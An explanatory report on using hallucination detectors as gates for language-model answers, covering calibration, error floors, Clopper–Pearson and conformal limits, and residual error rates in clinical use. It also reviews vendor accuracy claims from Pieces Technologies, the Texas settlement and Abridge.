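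*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that combined stated payoffs, a request for a confidence score and a short list of principles about honesty. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 1, and "I don't know" earned 0.4. At those payoffs a model should answer only if it is more than 70% likely to be right, so fewer than 30% of its answers should be wrong. On questions about obscure facts, the prompt cut the share of GPT-5 mini's answers that were wrong from 53.3% to 35.5%, still above the 30% limit, and the share of questions it answered fell from 97% to 56.4%. An ordinary threshold on the model's stated confidence, set so that it answered the same share of questions, did slightly better, with 32.3% of answers wrong. For the other two models in the main test, the prompt did better than the threshold.

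### Accurate probabilities and good rankings

The cost rule works only if the detector's scores are calibrated, meaning that about 1% of the answers with a score of 0.01 are wrong. Calibration alone doesn't make a detector useful as a gate. If 10% of a model's answers are wrong and a detector gives every answer a score of 0.10, the detector is perfectly calibrated, but no threshold can separate right answers from wrong ones. Conversely, a detector that scores every right answer at 0.6 and every wrong answer at 0.7 is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 0.65 separates them perfectly.

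Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, trained one version of a small Qwen model to state accurate confidence and another to rank its right answers above its wrong ones. On questions like those in the training data, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 5 percentage points for the calibrated version and 24 for the ranking version. But among the 10% of answers in which each version was most confident, the calibrated version got 53.5% right and the ranking version got 66.0%.

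A gate that aims for a target error rate needs only the detector's ranking of answers, because its operator can find the right cut-off by testing on labelled answers. The operator also doesn't have to put a number on H and W. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) prefer targets for that reason in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, and give the example of an autopilot that hands control back to the driver, for which these values would be hard to set.

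However, an error-rate target is weaker than a cost limit. Suppose a gate releases 100 answers, of which 95 each have a 0.1% chance of being wrong and five each have an 18% chance. The expected error rate is just under 1%, so the gate meets a 1% target. But with H = 99 and W = 1, the cost rule would have stopped all five risky answers.

### The risk–coverage curve

To see which targets are achievable, researchers sort a set of labelled answers from the lowest risk score to the highest. They move the threshold along the list and record the coverage and the residual error rate at each point. Plotting these against each other gives the risk–coverage curve. The error rate falls steeply as coverage falls if the detector is good, and stays flat if it is useless.

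*Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) gives several points on such curves for two models, Qwen and Jais. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers when each model answered only the questions it was most confident about.

| Questions answered | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 57% | 63% | 69% |
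| 80% | 39% | 54% | 62% | 68% |
| 60% | 31% | 49% | 59% | 66% |
| 40% | 22% | 44% | 55% | 63% |
| 20% | 10% | 35% | 45% | 54% |

The usual way to set a threshold is to label a held-out sample of answers, called a calibration set, and choose the loosest threshold that keeps the observed error rate within the target. For a target of 25%, Qwen could answer somewhere between 40% and 60% of the English questions. In the other three columns, the error rate stays above 25% even when four in five questions go unanswered. The English and Arabic questions came from different benchmarks, so language may not explain the whole difference, but a threshold that suits one set of questions clearly doesn't suit the other.

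### Why a high AUROC is not enough

AUROC averages over all pairs of one right and one wrong answer, but meeting a strict error target depends almost entirely on the answers with the lowest risk scores. For example, suppose two hypothetical detectors each score the same 1,000 answers, of which 100 are wrong.

Detector A gives 90 of the 100 wrong answers higher risk scores than any of the 900 right answers, but it gives the other ten the lowest scores of all. Its AUROC is 90%. Any threshold that releases a right answer also releases those ten, so the error rate is lowest when all 900 right answers are released with them. That rate is 1.1%, so the detector can't meet a 1% target at any threshold.

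Detector B gives its 400 lowest scores to correct answers and scores the other 600 answers at random. Its AUROC is only 72%, but it can release 400 answers without an error. A buyer who compared the two detectors by AUROC would choose the other one, which can't do the job.

Detector A's ten low-scoring errors are confidently wrong answers. They create an **error floor**, an error rate that the gate can't get below with any useful threshold. A gate that uses semantic entropy has to release either all the answers that score zero or none of them. If 400 answers score zero and 40 of them are wrong, the strictest threshold that releases any answers still has an error rate of 10%.

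### Error floors in four small models

In *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) tested whether gates meet their targets in practice. They used four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions from each of three sets: TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical questions based on research abstracts) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions without the answer options). The models got 52–72% right on TriviaQA, 36–50% on BioASQ and 17–23% on MedicalQA.

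The researchers computed semantic entropy from ten samples per question. They also trained a probe to predict, before the model began to write, whether its answer would be correct. A third detector combined the two scores. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for semantic entropy, the probe and the combination, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 88 / 81 / 86 | 74 / 67 / 70 | 69 / 64 / 67 |
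| Qwen3 4B | 84 / 89 / 91 | 72 / 71 / 72 | 65 / 67 / 68 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 75 / 75 / 79 | 78 / 75 / 76 | 70 / 76 / 79 |
| Ministral 8B | 82 / 75 / 80 | 81 / 76 / 79 | 77 / 57 / 63 |

Which detector was better depended on the model. Semantic entropy did better for Llama and Ministral on all three sets, while the probe did better for Qwen on TriviaQA. The two scores were only moderately correlated there, because many of Qwen's answers had an entropy of zero, whether right or wrong, while the probe gave these answers different risk scores, often higher for the wrong ones.

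AUROC can mislead, as the results for Ministral on BioASQ show. Semantic entropy reached an AUROC of 81%, its best result on that set, yet the detectors based on entropy or token probability could bring the error rate down to 15% only by releasing hardly any answers. When Phillips and colleagues set the threshold for a stricter target, the realised error rate on new questions stayed well above that target. Adding the probe reduced the minimum achievable error rate and brought the realised rates closer to their targets.

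For every model, they set thresholds for target error rates from 5% to 30% and averaged the distance between the target and the realised error rate. In the table, the figure before the slash is for semantic entropy alone and the figure after it is for semantic entropy combined with the probe, both in percentage points.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.1 / 4.9 | 7.3 / 9.5 | 33.2 / 41.4 |
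| Qwen3 4B | 4.5 / 7.7 | 19.7 / 38.9 | 59.8 / 37.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 21.5 / 5.7 | 9.4 / 7.9 | 51.9 / 65.7 |
| Ministral 8B | 3.6 / 2.9 | 7.1 / 6.1 | 19.6 / 53.2 |

A gap of 7 points is serious when the target is 5%, because the real error rate could be 12%. The very large gaps on MedicalQA are harder to interpret. When a threshold released no answers, the researchers used the model's overall error rate instead, so some of these figures may come from gates that blocked every answer. Such a gate is useless, but it doesn't harm anyone who can get the answer elsewhere.

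The paper presents the probe as a general improvement, and it mostly did improve the detectors that need less computation. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding it to average token probability cut the gap from 18.7 points to 7.0. Adding it to semantic entropy gave mixed results, narrowing the gap in five of the 12 cases and widening it in seven. AUROC also improved in five cases and worsened in seven. On BioASQ, the combination helped with Gemma and Ministral but nearly doubled Qwen's gap. So a probe can lower an error floor, but nobody can assume it will without testing it on the model in question.

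The study has several limits. Its models are far smaller than today's leading systems, which may give fewer or different confidently wrong answers. The answers, unlike clinical notes, were short enough for another language model to compare with a reference. The study also had about 150 questions per set for choosing the threshold and another 150 for testing it. If the gate releases 20% of 150 answers, each error among those 30 changes the error rate by more than 3 percentage points.

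### When a calibration set is lucky

Small numbers also affected a test by Luo and colleagues, who applied their models to medical licensing exam questions. The models answered 57–59% correctly overall, and the researchers aimed for 75% among released answers. They chose thresholds on 1,272 questions and tested them on 1,273 others.

With a target of 75%, the version trained for calibration got 81.0% of its released answers right on the first set but only 72.2% on the second. The version trained for ranking got 78.9% on both. Luo and colleagues take this as evidence that their method controls errors better. But the gates released very few answers: the calibrated version got 17 of 21 right on the first set and 13 of 18 on the second, and the ranking version got 30 of 38 right on each. If one more of those 18 answers had been right, the calibrated version would have reached 78%, above the target.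 The comparison is therefore weak evidence about which gate is safer, but it does show that these models answered very few questions under a 75% target, with even the ranking version leaving 97% unanswered.

The usual procedure is to try many thresholds on a calibration set and keep the loosest one that passes. This favors thresholds that pass partly by luck, so the chosen one tends to perform worse on new data than it did on the calibration set.

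### Putting an upper limit on the error rate

As *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) points out, the error rate observed on a calibration set can be lower than the true one by chance. Its remedy is to compare the target with a cautious upper limit instead, using a method that the statisticians C. J. Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934. The procedure has five steps:

1. Fix the model, the detector, the rule for judging an answer right or wrong, and a list of candidate thresholds.
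2. Draw a random sample of the cases that the gate will handle, and label the model's answers.
3. For each threshold, count the released answers, n, and the wrong ones among them, k.
4. Calculate the upper limit b for each threshold.
5. Take the loosest threshold whose upper limit is within the target.

The limit b is the solution of this equation:

Σ C(n, j) bʲ (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ, summed over j from 0 to k

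The left side is the probability of seeing k or fewer errors in n answers if the true error rate is b. The value δ is the risk of being wrong that the user accepts, often 5%. If the true rate were any higher than b, a result as good as the observed one would have a probability below 5%. With no errors at all, the equation reduces to (1 − b)ⁿ = δ, which is easy to solve by hand. Some values for δ = 5%:

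| Released answers | Wrong | Observed error rate | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 0% | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 1 | 1% | 4.7% |
| 299 | 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A hospital that wants to promise an error rate of 1% therefore needs at least 299 released answers with no errors. With 150 calibration questions, as in the study by Phillips and colleagues, the upper limit would be 2% even if the gate released every answer and all were right. In the medical exam test, 4 wrong answers out of 21 give an upper limit of 38%, and 8 out of 38 give about 35%, both well above the 25% allowed in the test.

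These limits hold for one threshold chosen in advance. With ten candidates, each has its own 5% chance of having a true error rate above its limit. *Risk-Controlled Lean-as-Judge for Natural-Language Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) uses the standard correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. For ten thresholds, δ falls from 5% to 0.5%, and a 1% target requires 528 released answers without an error instead of 299.

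The limit on the error rate also depends on the formula used. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) also describes Hoeffding's simpler limit, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2n) to the observed rate. For 299 answers without an error, it gives 7.1% where Clopper–Pearson gives 1.0%. If no threshold passes, the paper's procedure reports that the target is unattainable. This result is useful to a buyer, and it is less likely to come from the usual procedure, which accepts any threshold that looks good enough.

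The method works when its conditions hold. Geifman and El-Yaniv applied it to a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten categories, using about 5,000 labelled images and a δ of 0.1%. They set six target error rates from 1% to 6%, and the error rate on separate test images stayed below each target. At the 1% target, the system still classified 79% of the images. But a hospital chatbot may have none of this test's advantages: the classifier was right about 94% of the time before any gate, each image had an unambiguous label, and the test images came from the same collection as the calibration images.

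### Quotations from the Qur'an

Rushdi, Khan and Akengin applied the method to language models in *When the Model Shouldn't Cite*, presented in 2026 at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. Models sometimes misquote the Qur'an and the Hadiths, the reports of what the Prophet Muhammad said and did. A 2025 competition called IslamicEval tests systems on such passages, but each system must label every passage, however low its confidence.

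The researchers added a gate that abstained when too many of seven model outputs disagreed with the majority label for a passage. The outputs came from seven sets, some public and some from the researchers' own runs with models from different families. They used a 60/40 split of the labelled data for calibration and chose the threshold with a Clopper–Pearson limit, corrected for the number of thresholds tried. With seven outputs per passage, the number that disagree with the majority can take at most seven values, so there are few thresholds to correct for.

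When the gate abstained on 14% of passages, accuracy on the rest exceeded the best score on the competition's leaderboard. When it abstained on 44%, accuracy reached 94%. The Clopper–Pearson limit also supported thresholds in that range. These results come from the competition's development set because the test set's labels are not public, so the comparison with the leaderboard is only rough.

The true error rate can also be higher than the observed one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the calibration set had 200 passages and the gate released 112 of them, 7 with a wrong label. The observed error rate is 6%, but with δ set to 5% divided by seven, the number of thresholds, the upper limit on the true rate is 14%. A scholar who needs an upper limit of 6% would have to label many more passages or accept lower coverage.

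The seven models may all accept the same misquotation, but the upper limit accounts for such shared errors. When they are correctly labeled in the calibration set, they count as errors and raise the limit. A poor detector therefore reduces coverage, perhaps to zero, but doesn't invalidate the limit.

### Conformal guarantees

Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, uses ranks instead of an upper limit. Phillips and colleagues describe a version by Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), which makes an answer less specific until it meets a correctness guarantee. The same idea can work for a gate that deletes doubtful claims from an answer.

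A developer can set the threshold using 99 labelled answers. For each answer, the developer finds the loosest setting at which the gate removes every wrong claim. The developer then sorts the 99 settings from loosest to strictest and uses the 90th. A new answer also has such a setting. If the new answer is exchangeable with the other 99, meaning that it could just as well have been any of them, its setting is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. There is a 90% chance that it falls in the first 90, in which case the gate removes every wrong claim from the new answer. A 99% guarantee would require the strictest of the 99 settings, and with fewer than 99 labelled answers the gate could give that guarantee only by deleting everything.

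This guarantee covers all answers, including those left empty, whereas the Clopper–Pearson limit above covers only released answers. Suppose the gate deletes every claim in 80 of 100 answers, and 10 of the remaining 20 contain a wrong claim. Ninety of the 100 answers are free of wrong claims, so a 90% guarantee holds, but half of the answers that readers see contain one.

### What the guarantees leave open

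All of these guarantees depend on the labels. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) requires the rule for judging correctness to stay fixed from calibration onwards, but a fixed rule can still be inaccurate. If an automated judge misses a third of the errors and raises no false alarms, a gate with a certified error rate of 2% may have a true rate of 3%. If the labels count only false statements, the certified rate doesn't include omissions.

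The guarantee can also fail by chance. With δ at 5%, if 20 hospitals each calibrate their own gate, one of them might well have a true error rate above its target, and its calibration data would not show this. The guarantee covers only the system as it was during calibration and cases from the same population, so it no longer applies if the model or the mix of patients changes.

Even when all the assumptions hold, the promised error rate is only an average. Suppose a gate releases 1,000 answers about drug doses, 900 for adults and 100 for children. If 9 of the answers for adults and 11 of those for children are wrong, the overall error rate is 2%, which meets the target, but the rate for children is 11%. A doctor treating a child can't rely on the 2% figure, and a certificate for the whole gate wouldn't show her the higher rate.

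The hospital could calibrate separately for children. To promise an error rate of at most 1%, it would need 299 released answers about children, all of them correct, and as many again for every other group it wants to cover, such as pregnant women or patients with kidney failure. It may never collect enough for rare conditions. Even with a separate threshold, the hospital could promise only an average error rate across children, and the answer about a particular child could still be wrong.

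## How many errors still pass the gate

Most people who rely on a gate see only the answers it releases, so the residual error rate matters most to them. The same gate can produce very different rates in different settings.

If a model gets 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, a gate that stops 90% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones will stop 140 answers, 45 of them wrong. It releases the other 860, of which 5 are wrong, a residual error rate of 0.58%. If the model instead gets 300 of 1,000 harder questions wrong, the same gate still stops 90% of the errors, but 30 of the 660 answers it releases are wrong, and the residual error rate rises to 4.5%.

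| Wrong before the gate | Released | Wrong among released | Stopped | Wrong among stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 860 | 5 (0.58%) | 140 | 45 (32%) |
| 300 | 660 | 30 (4.5%) | 340 | 270 (79%) |
| 500 | 500 | 50 (10%) | 500 | 450 (90%) |

The pattern is easier to see in odds, the number of wrong answers for each right one. With a catch rate s and a false-alarm rate f:

odds after the gate = odds before the gate × (1 − s) / (1 − f)

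For this gate the factor is 0.10/0.90, so a pass divides the odds of an error by nine. The odds fall from 1:19 to 1:171 in the first row and from 3:7 to 1:21 in the second. An answer that passes is therefore still much more likely to be wrong if the question is about a rare disease than if it is one the model nearly always gets right. This assumes that the detector works equally well on both kinds of question, which is optimistic.

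The last row resembles many test sets. *Domain-Specific Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that HaluEval, a common benchmark, has a balanced mix of hallucinated and correct answers, while the mix in real use is uneven. On a balanced set, this gate has an F1 score of 0.90. With the same detector, F1 falls to 0.47 if 5% of answers are wrong.

### Finding the starting error rate

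A hospital therefore has to know how often its own model is wrong. Yesil Science's *Hospital AI Tool Hallucinates Twelve Percent of Time* (2026) describes a preprint by Bodanki and colleagues, who studied Epic IP Insights, a tool that summarises patient records, in a group of seven hospitals. The detector they built splits each summary into small factual units. It flagged 11.79% of the 40,452 units in 671 summaries.

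Yesil Science concludes that nearly one in eight facts was made up, but a flag rate is not an error rate. In the first row of the table, the gate stops 14% of answers when only 5% are wrong. The starting error rate is:

e = (flag rate − f) / (s − f)

If a detector catches 90% of errors and falsely flags 10% of correct units, a flag rate of 11.79% means that only 2.2% of units are wrong. The hospital detector was more accurate, agreeing with doctors on all but about nine of 295 units (96.95%). If it disagreed with them equally often on the other units, the true error rate was between 8.7% (if every disagreement was a false alarm) and 14.8% (if every one was a miss). This range is tentative because the 295 units came from only five summaries. The tool also used an average of only 5.8% of a patient's notes, and the flag rate doesn't count omissions.

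### Errors add up over a long note

If each claim in a clinical note has a probability r of being wrong, and the errors are independent, the chance that a note with n claims contains at least one error is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For a note with 50 claims, that chance is about 25% if r is 0.58% and 90% if r is 4.5%. To keep errors out of 99% of 50-claim notes, the hospital would need an error rate of 0.02% per claim.

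The hospital summaries averaged 60 units. If 11.79% of units were actually wrong, about 1.5% of the units released by the example gate would still be wrong, and roughly half of the summaries would contain at least one wrong unit.

Real errors are not independent, which changes how they are distributed across notes but not the average of 0.29 per note (50 × 0.58%). If no note had more than one error, 29% of notes would have one, but if errors always came in groups of five, only about 6% would have any. Independence is therefore close to the worst case for the share of notes affected. But when errors cluster, a doctor who finds one should expect more in the same note.

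Some evidence suggests that errors cluster. Masimov and colleagues confirmed 59 distinct errors, which occurred in answers to 39 of their 160 cardiology questions. If the errors had been scattered at random, they would have affected about 49 questions. Chakrabarti's runs of fabrications are a stronger example of clustering.

Missed errors also add up in the cardiology study. Masimov and colleagues found genuine errors in 1.7% of 1,920 final answers after the system had rewritten the claims it flagged, but this headline figure counts only errors that the checker was still flagging at the end. They estimated that 3.2% of accepted claims were wrong, which implies about 450 further errors among 14,274 accepted claims, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. If no answer had more than one of these errors, nearly a quarter of the answers would contain a wrong claim that the checker had accepted, or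 one in 20 at the low end of the range.

Errors can also spread between documents. In *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop* (2026), researchers added AI-written content with unsupported diagnoses to old hospital records, then had a language model summarise them. A clinician reviewed 24 cases and judged that 14 of the added diagnoses were possibilities the record didn't support. Seven of the 14 reappeared in the summaries, and the clinician thought five of those were likely to lead to unnecessary tests or a change in treatment. The sample is small and the notes were artificial, but a grounding check on the later summary could well pass such a diagnosis, because the earlier note is now part of the source.

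### The price of fewer false alarms

Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning's Razor* that detectors in real use often need a false-alarm rate below 1%, because each false alarm can trigger another attempt at the answer and keep the user waiting. They tested Lynx-8B, a model trained to recognise unsupported answers, on six datasets. The first two columns of the table below give their average results, and the others apply those rates to 1,000 answers, of which 50 are wrong. In the first row, the gate stops about two right answers for every wrong one, and someone has to deal with those right answers.

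| False-alarm rate | Catch rate | Right answers stopped | Wrong answers released | Residual error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.3% (default) | 82.9% | 164 | 9 | 1.1% |
| 5% | 60.5% | 48 | 20 | 2.1% |
| 3% | 53.0% | 29 | 24 | 2.5% |
| 1% | 35.4% | 10 | 32 | 3.3% |

Without a gate, the error rate would be 5%, so a gate limited to 1% false alarms removes only about a third of the errors. These figures are averages, and detection varies widely between datasets. At the 1% limit, Lynx-8B caught 57% of hallucinations on questions about Covid-19, 7% on RAGTruth and 5% on financial questions.

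Part of the problem was that Lynx-8B reasoned in writing before giving its verdict. Without this step, its overall accuracy fell from 83% to 72%, but its catch rate at a 1% false alarm rate rose from 35% to 47%. Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning pushed scores towards 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong, so a stricter threshold could no longer separate right verdicts from wrong ones. For another model, QwQ-32B, the catch rate was 39% with reasoning, 52% without it, and 58% when the two scores were averaged.

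Newer models have the same weakness. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and five decision models, which return a verdict with a probability but write no text. GPT-6 Sol had a confidence of at least 0.9 in 69% of its wrong verdicts.

They also found that two judges with the same accuracy can make opposite errors. On answers based on a supplied document, GPT-6 Sol and Perplexity's Decider both had a balanced accuracy (the average of accuracy on hallucinated answers and accuracy on clean ones) of about 83%. GPT-6 Sol missed 5.9% of hallucinated answers and raised false alarms on 28.8% of clean ones. The Decider missed 31.5% and raised false alarms on 3.2%. If 50 of 1,000 answers were wrong, GPT-6 Sol would release 3 wrong answers and stop 274 right ones, while the Decider would release 16 wrong answers and stop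 30 right ones. A customer chatbot might need the Decider's lower false-alarm rate, but a pharmacy that considers a wrong dose 99 times as bad as a missing one would do better with GPT-6 Sol.

### When a better model leaves the same errors

A better model doesn't necessarily make the released answers safer. Suppose the 5 errors that pass in the original example are confidently wrong answers, and the 45 that the gate catches are answers that vary when the model is asked the same question again. A new model fixes 30 of those 45 and none of the other 5. It gets 20 answers wrong instead of 50, but the same 5 reach the reader. The residual error rate falls only from 0.58% to 0.56%, and the catch rate drops from 90% to 75% with the same detector. A hospital that assumed the catch rate was still 90% would expect only 2 errors to pass.

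Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, found a similar pattern in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They called an error consistent if the model's main answer and 15 further samples all had the same meaning. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models got larger, but consistent errors stayed about as common or became slightly more common.

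They then tested detectors on each kind of error separately. The table gives the range of AUROC across four models and two question sets.

| Detector | Varying errors | Consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 65–86% | 46–63% |
| Model judges its own answer | 67–85% | 53–75% |
| Semantic entropy | 82–92% | 36–54% |
| Trained probe | 86–96% | 75–86% |
| Trained probe plus a probe on a second model | 89–98% | 81–93% |

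Every detector did worse on consistent errors, and semantic entropy did no better than guessing. Adding a probe on a second model recovered some of the lost performance. All of these models are now old, so the pattern may not hold for today's leading systems.

Liu and colleagues provide newer evidence that answers with fewer or subtler errors are harder to catch. The Decider caught 96% of document-based answers in which human annotators had marked three or more errors, but only 57% of those with one. It caught 42% of those with only subtle errors. A stronger checker can catch more of these answers. GPT-6 Sol caught 91% of those with a single error, though with the high false-alarm rate above.

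### Checks that miss the same errors

If each of two checks misses 10% of wrong answers and the misses are independent, both miss only 1%. But if both tend to miss the same answers, the figure is higher. For two checks with the same miss rate m and a correlation ρ between their misses:

share that both miss = m² + ρm(1 − m)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of two language-model judges. At that correlation, two checks would both miss 4.5% of wrong answers, more than four times the product of their miss rates. The table applies this to the example with 50 wrong answers, for a gate that stops an answer if either check flags it, and assumes the same correlation for false alarms.

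| Checks | Wrong answers released | Right answers stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 | 95 |
| Two, independent | 0.5 | 181 |
| Two, correlation 0.39 | 2.3 | 147 |
| Two, identical | 5 | 95 |

Adding more judges helps even less. A standard formula treats k judges with correlation ρ as equivalent to k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent votes, which gives 2.2 for nine judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

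The overlap can be even larger for confident errors. In the grading tests of *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models repeated one decision model's most confident errors in 96% of their verdicts on those cases, compared with 50% expected from independent judges. In hallucination detection, the overlap seems to vary with the type of error. Liu and colleagues examined items that the Decider, GPT-6 Sol or both misjudged. Both were wrong on 13% of these items when the task was to compare an answer with a document, but on 50% when it was to find a contradiction within a text.

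Fewer errors also count as shared under a strict definition. Tan and colleagues found that Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error as Qwen2.5-14B on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen2.5-14B consistently got wrong in the same way. So a second model can help, but a hospital has to measure how often both checks miss the same error.

Measurements of how independent detector runs are can easily leave out the errors that every run misses. In the best configuration that Masimov and colleagues tried, a single run caught 41% of the confirmed errors and three runs caught 80%, about what three independent runs would catch. But the calculation could not include errors that every run missed, so the runs may look more independent than they were.

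### Frequent errors and serious ones

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* (2025) examined 100 emergency visits and found that 42% of GPT-4's summaries contained a hallucination and 47% left out relevant information. But the average harm score was 0.57 out of 7, and only three errors scored 4 ("potential for permanent harm") or higher. GPT-4 is an old model, but the study shows that hallucinations can be common even when few are serious.

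A gate can have a low residual error rate and still miss the most harmful errors. Suppose that 2 of the 50 wrong answers in the example could kill a patient and the other 48 are trivial. A gate that misses 5 trivial errors has a catch rate of 90%, and so does a gate that misses both dangerous errors and 3 trivial ones.

Errors that look small can also be serious. Of the 59 errors that Masimov and colleagues confirmed, 42% concerned a number such as a cut-off or dose, and another 24% misstated the strength or logic of a recommendation. Only 10% cited part of a guideline for something it didn't contain. A slightly wrong cut-off is hard to notice, and it can decide whether a patient gets an operation. A hospital therefore needs separate catch rates for serious errors, but it has the fewest examples of them.

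### What a sample without errors can show

If a hospital checks n released answers and finds no errors, the upper limit b from the previous section solves (1 − b)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − b) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small b, ln(1 − b) is close to −b, so:

b ≈ 3/n

If n cases contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the usual 95% confidence level (the **rule of three**). This approximation works well for samples of about 30 or more.

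A doctor reviewed 100 accepted claims for Masimov and colleagues and found no invented clinical content. By the rule of three, up to about 3% of the 14,274 accepted claims, or roughly 430, could still be invented.

The rule assumes that the cases are independent and randomly sampled. Fifty claims from one note don't count as 50 independent cases if errors cluster, so a hospital should sample many notes rather than check a few in full. To show that fewer than 0.58% of released answers are wrong, it would have to check about 520 answers without finding an error. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 contains a fatal dose, it would have to check about 30,000 without finding one.

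## How developers have measured and advertised their gates

A hospital that can't run its own tests has to rely on the developer's figures, and three makers of software for clinical notes and summaries have each published a different kind. Pieces Technologies advertised the rate of errors left after checking, Abridge the share of errors caught, and TORTUS the fall in the number of errors that its own software detects. A hospital could learn how many errors reach its staff only from the Pieces figure, which the state of Texas disputed.

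### Pieces and one error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, uses generative AI to summarise hospital patients' records for staff. When it announced its first million summaries, it said its "severe hallucination rate" was below 0.1% and guaranteed by contract through a programme called SafeRead. It credited the low rate partly to human supervision and adversarial AI, a second system that checks the first one's output for faults.

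The company later advertised a limit 100 times lower. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, the company claimed that fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries contained a severe hallucination. It also put its "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001%, which is the same limit.

A spokesperson described the review process to Healthcare Dive. The system picks summaries at random, and the adversarial AI checks them against the medical record and flags any that may contain a severe hallucination. A physician then reviews the flagged summaries and corrects the severe hallucinations. The process works mainly as quality monitoring, since nobody corrects errors in summaries that the system didn't pick.

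By the rule of three, showing that severe hallucinations occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 summaries requires 300,000 randomly chosen summaries with none. The earlier limit of 0.1% would have required only 3,000. If reviewers found one severe hallucination, the sample for the stricter limit would have to grow to about 474,000. At five minutes per summary, one doctor would need more than 12 years to review 300,000 summaries.

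Pieces had produced enough summaries for such a sample, more than 5.4 million by September 2024. An AI can screen 300,000 of them cheaply, but if doctors read only the ones it flags, the count leaves out every error the AI missed. If the doctors confirmed two severe hallucinations among the flagged summaries, the rate would appear to be 0.67 per 100,000, within the advertised limit. But if the AI caught only 20% of severe hallucinations, the sample would contain ten, or 3.3 per 100,000. To measure the AI's catch rate, Pieces would need doctors to read summaries the AI had passed, a step the spokesperson didn't describe.

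### The Texas settlement

Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, investigated the advertised rates under the state's consumer protection law. In a press release, he called them "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived hospitals about the product's accuracy and safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using the product.

The Texas Attorney General and Pieces settled, and Holland & Knight (2024) date the court filing to late August 2024. Pieces paid no penalty. According to Orrick's *Texas Attorney General Reaches Novel Generative AI Settlement* (2024), for five years the company must not misrepresent its products, and any accuracy metric in its advertising must come with a definition and an explanation of how the company calculated it. Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, adds that Pieces can hire an independent auditor instead of disclosing these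 details. The company must also tell customers about known uses of its products that could cause harm.

Pieces told HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its hallucination rate accurately. It also said that Paxton's press release misrepresented the agreement, and that the agreement doesn't mention product safety. Paxton's office did not answer Healthcare Dive's questions about how it had investigated. The settlement doesn't establish a correct rate, so the public still doesn't know whether the advertised rate was wrong or by how much. The terms apply until 2029, though the state can end the agreement on request after one year.

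The company also argued that the industry has no standard for classifying the risk of hallucinations in clinical summaries. That is a fair point, because a narrow enough definition of "severe" could make almost any rate true. It also supports the disclosure rule, since a buyer can't interpret "1 in 100,000" without knowing what the company counted.

### Abridge's catch rate

Abridge sells software that listens to a patient's visit and drafts the clinical note. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a two-stage gate. The detector, a language model trained on more than 50,000 examples, rates how well the transcript and the patient's record support each claim and writes out its reasoning. A second system reads the claim and the reasoning, then corrects the claim, deletes it or dismisses the flag as a false alarm.

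In Abridge's example, a patient says he has taken Prozac for about two years, then corrects himself to Lexapro. The draft note lists Prozac. The detector picks up the correction, and the second system changes the drug to Lexapro before the doctor sees the note. Doctors still review every note and can look up the evidence behind each statement.

Abridge sorts claims into five levels of support, from directly supported to contradicted, and rates the severity of unsupported claims on three levels. Claims between the extremes of support are difficult to judge. If a doctor and patient discuss metformin and blood sugar monitoring but nobody says "diabetes", a note that mentions diabetes contains an inference that most clinicians would accept. Other inferences are more doubtful, and a catch rate depends on whether the company counts them as errors.

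Abridge tested its detector on an internal benchmark of more than 10,000 realistic encounters. These contained realistic claims and altered versions that the transcript supported to varying degrees or not at all. The detector caught 97% of the unsupported claims, while OpenAI's GPT-4o, now an old model, caught 82%. GPT-4o therefore missed 18% compared with the detector's 3%, which Abridge describes as "six times as many".

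Abridge doesn't give a false-alarm rate, so its 97% catch rate is hard to judge. If 2% of claims were unsupported and the detector wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, about five out of six flags would be wrong. The comparison with GPT-4o has the same weakness, since a stricter threshold might have raised that model's catch rate too.

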